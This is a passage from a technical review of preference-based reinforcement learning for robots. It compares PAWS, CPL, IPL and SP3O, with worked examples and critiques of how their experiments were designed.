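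Taranovic and colleagues set the target to 10% of the data for the Meta-World tasks and 30% for simulated locomotion. They interpret a 10% target with 500 comparisons to mean that segments from about 50 comparisons contribute meaningfully to the update. Their tests suggest that a small dataset needs a larger share, since 10% of it would be too little data to train a network.

Watson and Peters had already used this rule to optimise sequences of robot actions. They relate it to the cross-entropy method, a standard optimiser that keeps only the best k samples and weights them equally. When n_eff equals k, exponential weighting behaves similarly, except that the weights fall off gradually. A 10% target is therefore a soft version of imitating the top tenth of the segments. It still limits the distance from the data, because the effective sample size estimates another measure of divergence between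 the reweighted and original distributions.

The rule also helps in preference learning, where the learned scores have no natural zero or scale. Adding a constant to every step's score adds the same amount to every segment of equal length, which multiplies all the weights by one factor that cancels in n_eff and in the policy. The scale is also arbitrary when the labels always agree with one ranking, because the loss can then keep falling as all the gaps between scores widen. A model that trains for longer may end up with the same ranking but scores twice as large. A fixed λ would then make the policy much more selective, whereas with a target for n_eff, λ doubles along with the scores and the weights stay the same.

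However, the formula for effective sample size rests on several doubtful assumptions. It approximates how many samples, drawn directly from the desired distribution, would give an estimate as precise as the weighted samples do. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the formula to a 1992 report by the statistician Augustine Kong and shows the problems in its derivation. The most important flaw for PAWS is that the formula uses only the weights and ignores what the samples contain. Ten copies of one segment with equal weights count as ten samples. Ten overlapping segments from one good attempt at the door would also count as ten, although they contain little more information than the attempt itself.

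Watson and Peters offer another rule that chooses the number automatically, by picking the weighting with the highest estimated return after subtracting a penalty proportional to 1/√n_eff. This rule allows sharp weights on a large dataset because many segments still contribute. Taranovic and colleagues want a target that adapts to the data, but leave it to future work.

### One weight for every scoring

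The five-step door segment has three scorings that fit one comparison equally well. With λ = 0.5, a step-level update teaches the policy something different under each scoring. PAWS avoids this by using only the sum.

| Scores of the five steps | Step-level weights | Segment-level weight on every action |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 7.39, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7.39 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.49, 1.49, 1.49, 1.49, 1.49 | 7.39 |
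| (−1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.14, 2.72, 2.72, 2.72, 2.72 | 7.39 |

The segment-level weight is the product of the step-level weights in its row, so it is the same in all three rows and doesn't depend on which scoring the network learned.

The table also shows that the two kinds of update need different values of λ. Under the flat scoring, the step-level update gives this segment 1.49 times the weight of a segment whose scores are all zero, while the segment-level update gives it 7.39 times the weight. Summed scores vary more than individual scores, so comparing the updates at the same λ would mix up the effects of sharing a weight and weighting more aggressively.

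PAWS avoids the ambiguity only where the comparisons determine the sums. The segment that begins one step later has a sum of 0, 1 or 2.5 under the three scorings, so with λ = 0.5 its weight is 1, 7.39 or 148. If nobody has compared this segment with another, its weight depends on how the network divides credit. Using PAWS to weight a large set of unlabelled recordings would often lead to this problem.

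### Good and bad actions in the same segment

Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of giving every step in a segment the same weight. If the gripper hooks the handle and then pushes the wrong way, the hook gets the same low weight as the pushes. Similarly, when a segment recovers from an early mistake, the mistake is weighted as heavily as the recovery.

Averaging over many segments can still separate the good actions from the bad. The argument here follows from the PAWS objective and isn't in the paper. Suppose that states recur exactly and the policy can represent any choice of probabilities. The objective is then highest when π(a | s) is proportional to the total weight of the segments in which action a follows state s. This total is the number of such segments times their average weight. Split the segment advantage into A(s, a) and the rest of the sum. If the rest doesn't depend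 on which action the robot took in s, the average weight is

exp(A(s, a) / λ) × average of exp(rest / λ).

The second factor is the same for every action in that state, so it cancels. The policy is therefore proportional to the action frequencies in the data times exp(A(s, a)/λ). A step-level update with correct scores would produce the same policy at the same λ.

For example, suppose the gripper either hooks the handle, which scores −0, or slips off it, which scores −1. The scores of the remaining steps add up to 1 or −1, equally often in both cases. With λ = 1, a hook followed by bad steps gets a weight of 0.37, while a slip followed by good steps gets 1. Training on those two segments alone would favor slipping. But the average weight is 1.54 for a hook and 0.57 for a slip, a ratio of 2.72, or e¹. If both are equally common in the data, the policy learns to hook the handle 73% of the time.

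The averaging has a drawback, because the rest of the segment acts as noise and λ has to be large enough to limit its effect. If segments have 64 steps and step advantages are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, λ must be about 0.66 times the standard deviation of the quantity in the exponent for n_eff to be 10% of a large dataset. The table gives the probability that the policy chooses the better of two equally common actions whose advantages differ by σ.

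| Quality of the recorded actions | Update | λ | Better action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from step to step | One weight per segment | 5.3σ | 55% |
| Independent from step to step | One weight per step, correct scores | 0.66σ | 82% |
| The same throughout each segment | One weight per segment | 42σ | 82% |

Sharing one weight across a segment does no harm if the segment is good or bad throughout, but if quality changes at random from step to step, the better action gets barely more weight than the worse one. Recordings from people or robots of different skill probably have fairly consistent quality within each segment. Taranovic and colleagues make this argument in defence of their choice. The middle row also assumes that the step scores are correct, and a few hundred comparisons may not be enough to learn them accurately.

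Averaging over more segments does not help when the scores of later steps are correlated with an action but not caused by it. Suppose a skilled operator always takes a needless detour to the handle, which scores −1, then pulls well, and the remaining steps add 3. A clumsy operator goes straight to the handle, which scores 0, but then fumbles, and the remaining steps add −3. The two segment advantages are 2 and −3. With λ = 1, the weights are 7.39 and 0.05, so the policy learns to take the detour 99% of the time. A step-level update with correct scores would take it 27% of the time. More recordings of the same two operators would only make the wrong result more certain. Correcting it would require recordings of someone who pulls well without the detour, or badly after it.

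Some of the noise comes from steps before the action, which the action can't have influenced. Weighting each action by the sum from its step to the end of the segment would remove this noise. But the comparisons covered whole segments, so the utility model would have to score shorter pieces than it was trained on, which would bring back part of the original mismatch.

Averaging also works only if similar states recur. Because the weights are never negative, PAWS can't directly lower the probability of a bad action and can only give more weight to competing actions. If a state appears in one segment and resembles nothing else in the data, the recorded action has no competition, and a flexible enough policy will copy it however small its weight. Step-level weighting with exponential weights has the same weakness. In practice, a neural network produces similar outputs for nearby states, so the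 actions recorded in those states compete to some extent, but with 50 comparisons there may be few good alternatives nearby.

For mixed segments, Taranovic and colleagues propose learning how the weight should vary within a segment, perhaps with an attention layer, while still training on whole segments. One could multiply the segment weight by a learned factor for each step, with the factors in a segment averaging 1. Setting every factor to 1 would give back PAWS. The Preference Transformer already learns weights within a segment from comparisons alone, but a label on a whole segment constrains these weights as loosely as it constrains the step scores. Learning the factors from the same few hundred labels could therefore bring back the ambiguity that PAWS avoids.

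## Fitting the policy directly to preferred segments

Standard RLHF and PAWS both learn scores from comparisons and then train a policy on those scores. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) combines the two stages by using the policy's own action probabilities as the scores.

### From advantages to probabilities

CPL starts from **maximum-entropy reinforcement learning**, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random as well as for doing the task. At each step the policy earns the usual reward plus a bonus of −α log π(a | s), which is larger for less probable actions. The number α sets how much randomness is worth. In any state, the best policy maximises

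Σ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s)],

where the sum runs over the available actions. This has the same form as the problem PAWS solves for segments, and so does the answer: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Dividing by the sum of these terms makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this theory the value V(s) is α times the logarithm of that sum, so

π*(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α) = exp(A*(s, a) / α),

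and therefore A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s).

Suppose α = 1 and the best policy pulls the door handle 90% of the time and lets go 10% of the time. Pulling then has an advantage of −0.11, and letting go has an advantage of −2.30. Even the better action has a slightly negative advantage because the policy doesn't always choose it.

Hejna and colleagues combine this with the view, still open to dispute, that people prefer the segment with less regret. The sum of a segment's optimal advantages becomes α times the sum of its log-probabilities, and the loss for one comparison is

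loss = −log logistic(α [Σ log π(winner's actions) − Σ log π(loser's actions)]).

The general version also discounts later steps, but the discount factor is 1 in the experiments. The loss is the same one PAWS uses to fit its utility model, with α log π(a | s) in place of A(s, a). Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for training chatbots, is the special case in which both segments are one step long and start from the same state.

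For example, suppose α = 1 and each segment has three steps. The current policy gives the actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and those in the other segment 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and the products are 0.1 and 0.2. The predicted probability of the person's actual choice is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 33%, and the loss is 1.10. If training raises the preferred segment's probabilities to 0.6 each and lowers the other segment's to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, the products become 0.216 and 0.08, the predicted probability rises to 73%, and the loss falls to 0.32.

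### What normalisation settles

The probabilities in each state have to sum to 1, so no constant can be added to all of CPL's scores. This removes the arbitrary level that reward learning has to fix by rescaling. Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, normalisation also lets CPL recover the optimal policy, provided that people choose by regret.

The proof shortens the segments one step at a time. If two policies predict the same choices, their total scores for any segment can differ only by a constant. The probabilities of all possible last actions sum to 1 under both policies, so their scores for segments without the last step also differ only by a constant. Repeating this down to single steps shows that the constant is zero. The argument also covers cases where reward learning failed, such as a gait that repeats within every segment and states that occur only near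 the start of an episode.

CPL also always learns the optimal policy for some reward function, however few comparisons it has. This guarantee is weak because any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for the reward α log π(a | s), so an untrained network has the property too.

With few comparisons, the ambiguity about single steps returns. A policy that gives the winner's three actions probabilities of 0.24, 0.9 and 1 has the same product, 0.216, as one that gives each of them 0.6. The two policies predict the same choice, but the first usually goes wrong at the first step. Taranovic and colleagues write that direct methods implicitly avoid the problem of assigning reward to steps, but CPL does not fully avoid it. Its log-probabilities are step scores that training checks only in sums, while the robot acts on them one step at a time, which is the same mismatch that Taranovic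 and colleagues object to in standard RLHF.

CPL handles luck better than PAWS because it can score actions but not states. In the gamble that succeeds 10% of the time, lucky and unlucky segments contain the same risky action. Suppose the gamble is the only real choice in the segment, its outcomes occur at their natural rates when people compare it with the safe action, and people always prefer the better result. The risky action then wins 10% of its comparisons, so with α = 1 CPL learns to take it 10% of the time. PAWS, with λ = 0.5, took it 85% of the time. However, CPL learns only from how often the gamble wins, so it would take the gamble just as rarely if the lucky outcome were a thousand times better than the safe one.

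### Actions that nobody compared

The loss specifies how probable the winner's actions should be relative to the loser's, but it doesn't limit how much probability goes to actions that appear in neither segment. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. People compare only the first two and prefer each equally often. A policy that chooses these two with probability 0.5 each fits the comparisons perfectly, but so does one with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes an action nobody has judged.

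This is a practical danger for a robot with continuous actions. In the Meta-World experiments, the policy outputs a mean action with a fixed spread, and the log-probability of a recorded action is minus its squared distance from that mean. Moving the mean away from an action in the losing segment lowers the loss whatever the direction, even toward actions that appear nowhere in the recordings.

Their main remedy is a **bias term** that multiplies the loser's sum by a number b between 0 and 1:

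loss = −log logistic(α [Σ log π(winner's actions) − b Σ log π(loser's actions)]).

Raising the probabilities of both segments by the same factor now lowers the loss. With α = 1 and b = 0.5, the policy that stays with the two compared actions has a loss of 0.88 in the three-action example, and the one that favours the unseen action has a loss of 1.43. Without the bias term, both have a loss of 0.69. However, the bias term also means the policy no longer matches the frequencies of people's choices exactly.

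The KL variant first trains a reference policy μ on the recordings by behaviour cloning, then replaces log π(a | s) with log(π(a | s)/μ(a | s)). An action now scores well if the policy takes it more often than μ does. The formula comes from maximising reward while penalising KL divergence from μ instead of rewarding randomness. The reference doesn't break the tie by itself, because the loss still compares only the two recorded actions and probability can still move to the third without raising the loss. The KL variant that Hejna and colleagues tested therefore keeps a bias term, with b = 0.75. They also tried adding a behaviour-cloning term to the loss, but the bias term worked best overall.

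### How CPL performed in its own tests

For each of six Meta-World tasks, Hejna and colleagues recorded 2,500 attempts by a mediocre policy, with random noise added to its actions. These policies succeeded 44% of the time on average. The team cut the recordings into segments of 64 steps and labelled pairs of segments with a program that estimated regret from an expert policy. One dataset had 2,500 segments and a label for every possible pair, about 3.1 million labels. The other had 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, so each segment appeared in one comparison.

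They compared CPL with P-IQL, which learned a reward from the same labels, and with a policy that first imitated all the segments and then only the preferred ones. The success rates below are averages over the six tasks, calculated from the per-task results.

| Input and data | CPL | P-IQL | Imitating preferred segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured state, 2,500 segments, all pairs | 66.6% | 56.2% | 51.3% |
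| Measured state, 20,000 segments, 10,000 pairs | 67.9% | 63.1% | 51.4% |
| Camera images, 2,500 segments, all pairs | 64.5% | 61.5% | 53.3% |
| Camera images, 20,000 segments, 10,000 pairs | 65.4% | 64.9% | 53.9% |

CPL has a clear lead when the policy receives measured positions, but it ties with P-IQL when the policy receives images and each segment has one comparison. Imitating the best 10% of attempts, ranked by the true reward, succeeded 48% of the time. CPL beat that, so it did more than copy the best recordings. PPO, an online algorithm, averaged about 60% success on measured states despite collecting 3.84 million extra steps of experience.

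Training from images took 10.2 hours on one graphics card, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. But computing the loss requires every step of both segments at once, so long segments take a lot of memory.

Two features of the design favour CPL. The labels follow regret, as CPL assumes preferences do, although P-IQL can also learn a useful reward from such labels. The more important feature is the large number of labels. People could rank the 2,500 segments instead of labelling all 3.1 million pairs, but sorting them would still take about 25,000 comparisons. Even the smaller set has 20 times as many comparisons as the larger budget in the PAWS experiments.

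Hejna and colleagues tested CPL with scarce human labels, using 100 or 500 comparisons per dataset from the Preference Transformer work. They first fitted a model to these comparisons that reads two whole segments and predicts which one the person would choose, then trained CPL on many more pairs labelled by this model. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, CPL scored 109, against 89 for P-IQL and 87 for the Preference Transformer. On one set from a walking robot, CPL scored 48, against 72 for P-IQL and 77 for the Preference Transformer. The team suspects that the person who labelled the walking data followed a fixed rule that didn't reflect regret. On the other two datasets, CPL scored 109 and 72, slightly below the Preference Transformer.

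### Other ways to remove the reward model

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) removes the reward network but keeps the Q-function. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, start from the equation that links the two for a fixed policy and solve it for the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected V(s′).

In the door task with γ = 0.9, the right move from five steps away has a Q of 0.656 and leads to a state worth 0.729. The implied reward is 0.656 − 0.9 × 0.729, or zero, which is correct because this step doesn't finish opening the door. IPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts Q until they predict people's choices. It alternates this with an ordinary update of V, such as the one in IQL, so that Q comes to describe the best policy rather than an arbitrary one. A penalty on large implied rewards fixes their level, since the rewards and Q could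 otherwise keep growing.

In tests with human labels, IPL was competitive with methods that learn rewards using transformers, used fewer parameters, and varied less between runs. Unlike CPL, it has a value function, so it can carry credit from one segment back to an earlier one. It also assumes that people judge segments by partial return, and its implied step rewards are no better determined than explicitly learned ones.

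An and colleagues introduced Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO) in 2023. It scores how closely a policy's actions match those recorded in a segment, and trains the policy to match preferred segments more closely than rejected ones. CPL borrowed both its bias term and the segment-level predictor for scarce human labels from DPPO. Taranovic and colleagues point out that DPPO relies on a large set of unlabelled recordings. When they ran it without one, it did worse than every other method they tested.

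Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL), by Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), deals with recordings that come from different policies. CPL scores recorded actions only by their probability under the policy in training, regardless of which policy produced them. But a clumsy operator and a skilled one may take the same action and then continue very differently. PPL defines regret relative to the policy that produced each segment, which adds a KL term to the loss. Cho and colleagues report significant improvements on offline control tasks and good results online. The method is better suited to recordings from known policies than to those whose source wasn't recorded.

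A version of CPL for safety adds a label to each segment that marks it as safe or unsafe. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, argue that over long tasks, errors in a learned reward and a learned cost accumulate. Their method, PRESA, learns neither. It scores a segment as in the KL variant, by summing β log(π(a | s)/μ(a | s)), where β plays the part of α, and subtracts the average score of the recorded segments to get a number u. With weights that balance the two groups, the safety loss is

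1 − logistic(u) for a safe segment, and 1 − logistic(−u) for an unsafe one.

PRESA then minimises the CPL loss subject to a constraint based on the safety loss, which it enforces with a Lagrange multiplier. Gong and colleagues report that it beat even offline methods given the true reward and cost.

The safety loss lowers the probability of every action in a segment labelled unsafe, even if only one collision made it unsafe. The slope of the loss also shrinks from 0.25 at u = 0 to 0.05 at u = 3, so an unsafe segment gets little correction once the policy strongly favours it. PRESA may rarely reach that point if training starts from the reference policy, where u is zero for every segment.

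### Changing weights and fixed weights

CPL and PAWS both multiply every action in a segment by one number, but they get the number in different ways. Let ∇log π(a | s) be the direction in which to change the network so as to raise the log-probability of an action fastest. Without the bias term, one comparison moves a CPL policy in the direction

α(1 − P) [Σ ∇log π(winner's actions) − Σ ∇log π(loser's actions)],

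where P is the probability that the current policy gives to the person's choice. PAWS moves its policy in the direction

Σ_τ exp(A(τ)/λ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ),

and computes the weights before policy training begins. The table follows one pair as a CPL policy improves, with α = 1. The PAWS weights assume segment advantages of 1 and −1 and λ = 1.

| Product of winner's probabilities | Product of loser's probabilities | P | CPL weights (winner, loser) | PAWS weights (winner, loser) |
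|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% | 0.67, −0.67 | 2.72, 0.37 |
| 0.216 | 0.08 | 73% | 0.27, −0.27 | 2.72, 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 95% | 0.05, −0.05 | 2.72, 0.37 |

CPL's updates come mostly from pairs that the policy ranks contrary to their labels. This is efficient when the labels are right, but a good policy also ranks mislabeled pairs contrary to their labels, so CPL keeps making large updates to fit the mistakes. In PAWS, a mistaken label can affect the policy only through the utility model, which may have averaged out the error across similar segments.

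The negative weights let CPL make a bad action less likely even where the data contain no better one, which PAWS can't do. They also penalise good segments that lose to better ones. If two expert attempts are compared, PAWS can give both a high weight, while CPL pushes the loser down as hard as it pushes the winner up. Further comparisons would correct this, because the loser would beat most other segments. With one comparison per segment, the policy has to learn from similar segments elsewhere that the loser was good. This may partly explain why more comparisons per segment helped CPL on all but one of the tasks. Hejna and colleagues credit the more informative pairs in a denser dataset.

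The two methods also learn different policies. The PAWS objective has one best set of action probabilities for every recorded state, but these probabilities still contain noise from the other steps in each segment. CPL is in effect a logistic regression with a coefficient for each state and action. As one action's coefficient comes to explain part of the choices, P changes and the remaining updates go to the other coefficients. With enough varied comparisons, CPL can therefore separate a good hook on the handle from the bad pulls that followed. With too few, many policies fit equally well, and if the labels never conflict, the unregularised loss has no minimum, so training keeps moving probabilities towards 0 and 1.

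### When comparisons are scarce

Taranovic and colleagues argue that direct methods struggle with complex reasoning and with few preferences because they have no reward model to capture how different steps depend on one another. Their own benchmark supports the claim about scarce data, since CPL scored lower on average than behaviour cloning when given 50 comparisons. Their explanation is less convincing, because PAWS with a plain network, which can't represent such dependencies, did about as well as PAWS with a transformer.

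The difference in the weights explains it better. In PAWS, 50 comparisons only have to produce a rough ranking of segments, and the policy then learns by imitation with positive weights. A poor ranking makes PAWS more like behaviour cloning, as long as many segments keep a substantial weight. In CPL, the same 50 comparisons have to shape the action probabilities directly, and a flexible network can satisfy them by making the actions in the losing segments less likely in ways that don't help with the task.

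The argument for direct methods is that a learned utility model adds its own errors. Hejna and Sadigh describe how errors in the reward pass to the Q-function and then to the policy, and IPL's lower variance between runs is consistent with this. The argument applies strongly to P-IQL, which goes through all these stages, but less to PAWS, which has no Q-function and never uses the score of a single step. PAWS still gives too much weight to a segment that the model overrates. When Hejna and colleagues had only a few hundred human labels, they also fitted a separate model first, which judged whole segments.

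## Policy gradients from segment comparisons and the choice of segment length

Like CPL, SP3O doesn't learn a utility model, but it collects new comparisons after every round of training, whereas CPL fits a policy to a fixed set. SP3O uses these comparisons to estimate the **policy gradient**, the direction in which a small change to the policy network raises expected return fastest. It doesn't use a critic, the extra network that many policy gradient methods train to estimate the value of each state.

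### One round of SP3O

Assmus and colleagues repeat five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories. A frozen copy of this policy serves as the reference policy, π_ref.
2. Cut the trajectories into segments of L steps and draw pairs of segments at random. The two segments in a pair don't have to start from the same state.
3. Ask for M judgements on each pair.
4. Convert p, the share of judgements that favour segment 1, into an estimated difference in return, D = log(p / (1 − p)).
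5. Weight each D by how probable the two segments are under the policy in training, and change the policy to raise the average. After several such updates, the new policy becomes the reference and the next round begins.

Step 4 inverts the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate D from p, the fraction of judgements favouring segment 1. If 30 of 50 judgements favour segment 1, D is 0.41, and if 45 do, D is 2.20. With a single judgement, or 50 unanimous ones, p is 0 or 1 and D is infinite. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) avoids this by keeping p a fixed distance from 0 and 1. The published SP3O algorithm has no such step, though any implementation needs some limit. The largest finite D that 50 judgements can produce is 3.89, so the method can't distinguish a clear preference from an overwhelming one.

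In step 5, the quantity to maximise for one pair is D × ρ₁ × ρ₂. Here ρ₁ is the product of the ratios π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) over the steps of segment 1. ρ₂ is the same kind of product for segment 2, but it uses the policy from just before the latest update. The ratios correct for the fact that the segments came from π_ref and not from the policy in training. If the new policy makes each of 20 actions 1% more probable than π_ref did, ρ₁ is 1.01²⁰, or 1.22. Before any limits on the ratios, one pair moves the policy in the direction

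D × ρ₁ × ρ₂ × Σ ∇log π(segment 1's actions).

Every action in a segment gets the same weight, as in PAWS, but the weight is negative when the segment loses. SP3O uses each pair twice, the second time with the segments swapped and the sign of D reversed.

Products of many ratios can become extreme, so SP3O follows PPO in clipping each ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Because the clip applies to each step and not to the product, a clipped ρ₁ can still reach 2.5 for five steps, 38 for 20 steps and about 9,100 for 50 steps, so clipping is a much weaker safeguard for long segments.

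### Why differences in return are enough

SP3O's objective generalises that of P3O, a method for training language models. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, start from the ordinary policy gradient, which weights ∇log π(y) by the score r(y) of a response y. Subtracting the same baseline from every score leaves the average direction unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1. The usual baseline is the policy's average score, and a second response to the same prompt gives an estimate of it. Averaging over both orders of the pair gives

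½ (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) [∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)].

P3O uses only the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect. The constant does affect PPO, even though comparisons can't determine it. Assmus and colleagues describe P3O as free of reward models, which is true of the version they ran, but the original P3O takes the score differences from a trained reward model.

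P3O treats a whole response as one action and compares only responses to the same prompt. SP3O drops this restriction and compares segments that start in different states, which adds noise. In the door task, people will usually prefer a segment that starts with the gripper on the handle to one that starts with it far away, whatever the arm does in either. D then gives credit to every action in the segment that started closer. The effect averages out over many pairs, because the starting state doesn't depend on the actions that follow it. If people allowed for the head start, the gradient estimates would have the same average direction and less noise.

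Zhang and Ying's method, ZPG, compares two policies instead. It nudges all the parameters of the policy network in one random direction, records trajectories from the original and nudged policies, and has M people compare each pair. ZPG then moves the parameters in that direction if the nudged policy tends to win, or in the opposite direction if it tends to lose. Each round measures the slope of the return in only one direction, while a policy network may have thousands of parameters. A smaller nudge gives a more local slope but magnifies any error in D.

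Zhang and Ying prove that ZPG reaches a policy where the gradient is nearly zero, which may be only a local optimum. Their upper bound on the number of human answers needed grows with the eighth power of the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies it by 256. In a test on a grid of 25 squares, with a policy of only 100 parameters, they used 1,000 pairs and 1,000 simulated answers per pair for every update. ZPG ended with an average return of 1.94 ± 0.09, against 1.80 ± 0.09 for a reward model with PPO. DPO scored −4.13. Its loss assumes that an action always has the same result, but in this test each move had a 40% chance of being reversed.

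### Return beyond the end of the segment

If a segment shows the gripper approaching the handle but stops before the door opens, it contains no reward. A judge who counted only the rewards inside it would see no reason to prefer it. Assmus and colleagues therefore assume that people score a segment by

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(L−2) r_(L−1) + γ^(L−1) Q̂(s_L, a_L).

Q̂ is the viewer's estimate of the return from the last step onwards if the policy that produced the segment continues. This estimate may be wrong by up to ν in either direction. Unlike partial return, the model takes the future into account, but the viewer only has to guess how the robot on the screen will carry on. Regret would instead require some knowledge of the best policy.

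The paper uses this model in its first theorem to justify training on segments. When π_ref is the current policy, the gradient computed from segments equals the true policy gradient multiplied by 1 − γ^L. With γ = 0.99 and L = 20, the segment gradient points in the same direction as the true gradient but is only 18% as long, and a larger step size compensates for the shorter length.

The proof treats each segment as a separate short task whose last step gives the Q-value instead of the ordinary reward. The policy gradient depends on how often the policy visits each state and on the Q-value of each action there, and cutting the trajectory into segments changes neither.

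- **The Q-values stay the same** because the last payment includes all the return that the cut removed. Take the gripper that is five correct moves from an open door, with γ = 0.9. A segment of the first three moves contains no reward. At the third move the reward is two steps away, so its Q-value is 0.9², or 0.81. Discounted to the start of the segment, this is 0.9² × 0.81 = 0.656, the same as the return from the full trajectory.
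- **The visits stay the same** because the segments together cover the whole trajectory. A segment that starts t steps into a trajectory has a weight of γᵗ when SP3O draws pairs, which reproduces the discounting that the cut would otherwise have reset.

The policy that produces the second segment has no effect on the gradient, because its return doesn't depend on the parameters in training.

The theorem assumes that viewers know the Q-value exactly and that D equals the true difference in return. It also holds only for the first update of each round. After that, the policy differs from π_ref, but the judgements still reflect how π_ref would have continued. Training in the robot experiments makes five passes over each batch, so most of the updates are approximations, as in PPO.

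### A bound on the error for each segment length

Viewers don't know the Q-value exactly, and a short segment leaves more of the return for them to guess. A long segment leaves less to guess but uses up more viewing time. Assmus and colleagues analyse this trade-off by assuming that a judge can watch N steps in total per update, which allows N/(2L) pairs. They then estimate the policy's expected return in the short task by averaging the scores of N/(2L) segments. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of this estimate is at most

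(1/(1 − γ)) √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) ν.

The first term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from its expected value. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, every segment's score lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Longer segments mean fewer samples. The second term is the viewer's error about the future after the segment, which shrinks as L grows because that future starts later and is discounted more.

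Suppose that γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and ν = 20, which is a fifth of the highest possible return.

| Segment length L | Bound at N = 10,000 | Bound at N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 20.2 |
| 20 | 25.1 | 17.4 |
| 400 | 38.8 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 60.7 | 6.1 |

With 10,000 steps, single-step segments have the lowest bound, because longer segments leave fewer to average, which adds more error than the extra length removes. With a million steps, the best length is about 370. More data therefore favours longer segments, though in this example the best length jumps from 1 at N = 15,000 to about 120 at N = 20,000.

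The bound is too loose to choose a length in practice. It covers the estimate of a policy's return, but training needs the gradient, whose noise also depends on how many actions share each weight. It leaves out errors in D that come from a limited number of judgements. It also assumes the worst case for the viewer's errors. If a viewer overrates the future by 20 in every segment, the bound includes the full error, even though the comparison cancels it. Random errors average out over many pairs. The harmful errors are those tied to particular behaviour, such as overrating a fast gait that usually ends in a fall.

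The budget also counts steps watched rather than judgements made. Christiano's team found that people take disproportionately long to judge very short clips, so the bound understates the human time that very short segments require.

### The robot experiments

Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Ant, which has four legs, HalfCheetah, which runs on two, and Swimmer, which moves like a snake. They left out robots whose episodes often end early, because they wanted to vary task length. They trained a random policy with each method for 100 updates and averaged the results over 100 runs. SP3O used segments of 5, 20 or 50 steps, while P3O, ZPG and Online DPO compared whole trajectories. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to fresh pairs from the current policy.

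The table gives the change in the final policy's average reward per step as the trajectories became longer.

| Robot | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Rose | Rose | Flat | Fell |
| HalfCheetah | Flat | Fell | Flat | Fell |
| Swimmer | Rose | Fell | Fell | Fell |

On every robot, at least one of SP3O's three segment lengths beat the other methods at the longest horizon. Clipping worked better than a KL penalty or no limit on Ant and HalfCheetah, while all three approaches did about equally well on Swimmer. The paper reports a similar benefit from segments when training a language model to be less toxic.

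They then tested segment lengths from 5 to 40 on HalfCheetah with 1,000-step trajectories, using six viewing budgets from a sixteenth to twice the original, and averaged the results over 4,000 runs. The best length never fell as the budget grew, which is the direction the bound predicts.

### What the simulated judge knew

In these experiments, a program compared the segments instead of people. It calculated the probability of each choice from the true rewards and then drew 50 random answers per pair. For the return after the end of a segment, it used the rewards that the robot went on to earn in the same trajectory, which a person watching the segment wouldn't have seen.

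This matters most for short segments. If the reward is constant, γ = 0.99 and the trajectory continues for a long time, 5% of the discounted return from the start of a five-step segment comes from the segment itself. The figure is 18% for 20 steps and 39% for 50. The simulated judge's answers about short segments therefore depended mainly on events that the segments didn't show.

It also undermines the test of segment length. The judge's score adds the rewards inside the segment to the discounted rewards after it, which gives the return from the segment's first step. A 5-step segment and a 40-step segment with the same first step therefore get the same score. In the bound, longer segments help by giving the judge more information, but they can't do that for this judge. The trade-off in the HalfCheetah test must have another cause, perhaps that longer segments interact differently with the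 clipping and the step size. A fairer test would use real people, or a judge that has to predict the future from the segment alone.

How SP3O compares with other methods depends on how one measures the amount of feedback. The judge saw the same number of steps with every method except ZPG, so it could compare many more pairs with SP3O. The numbers below follow from the set-up for trajectories of 1,000 steps.

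| What the judge compares | Pairs per update | Answers per update |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories (P3O and Online DPO) | 45 | 2,250 |
| Segments of 50 steps | 900 | 45,000 |
| Segments of 20 steps | 2,250 | 112,500 |
| Segments of 5 steps | 9,000 | 450,000 |

With segments of 20 steps, SP3O received 50 times as many answers as P3O. At the three to five seconds that Christiano's contractors took per pair, people would need 94 to 156 hours to provide the answers for one update, and training ran for 100 updates. Christiano's robot tasks needed only 700 comparisons each. The tasks and training lengths were different, but a gap this large suggests that a reward model saves a lot of human effort. The SP3O experiments include no method with a learned reward, so they can't show whether leaving out the reward model improves the final policy.

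Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O needs extensive feedback throughout training and suggest using the method where answers are easy to get, for example from a fixed rule or another AI system. They also suggest replacing some of the human answers with a learned preference model, though this could bring back the problems of a reward model.

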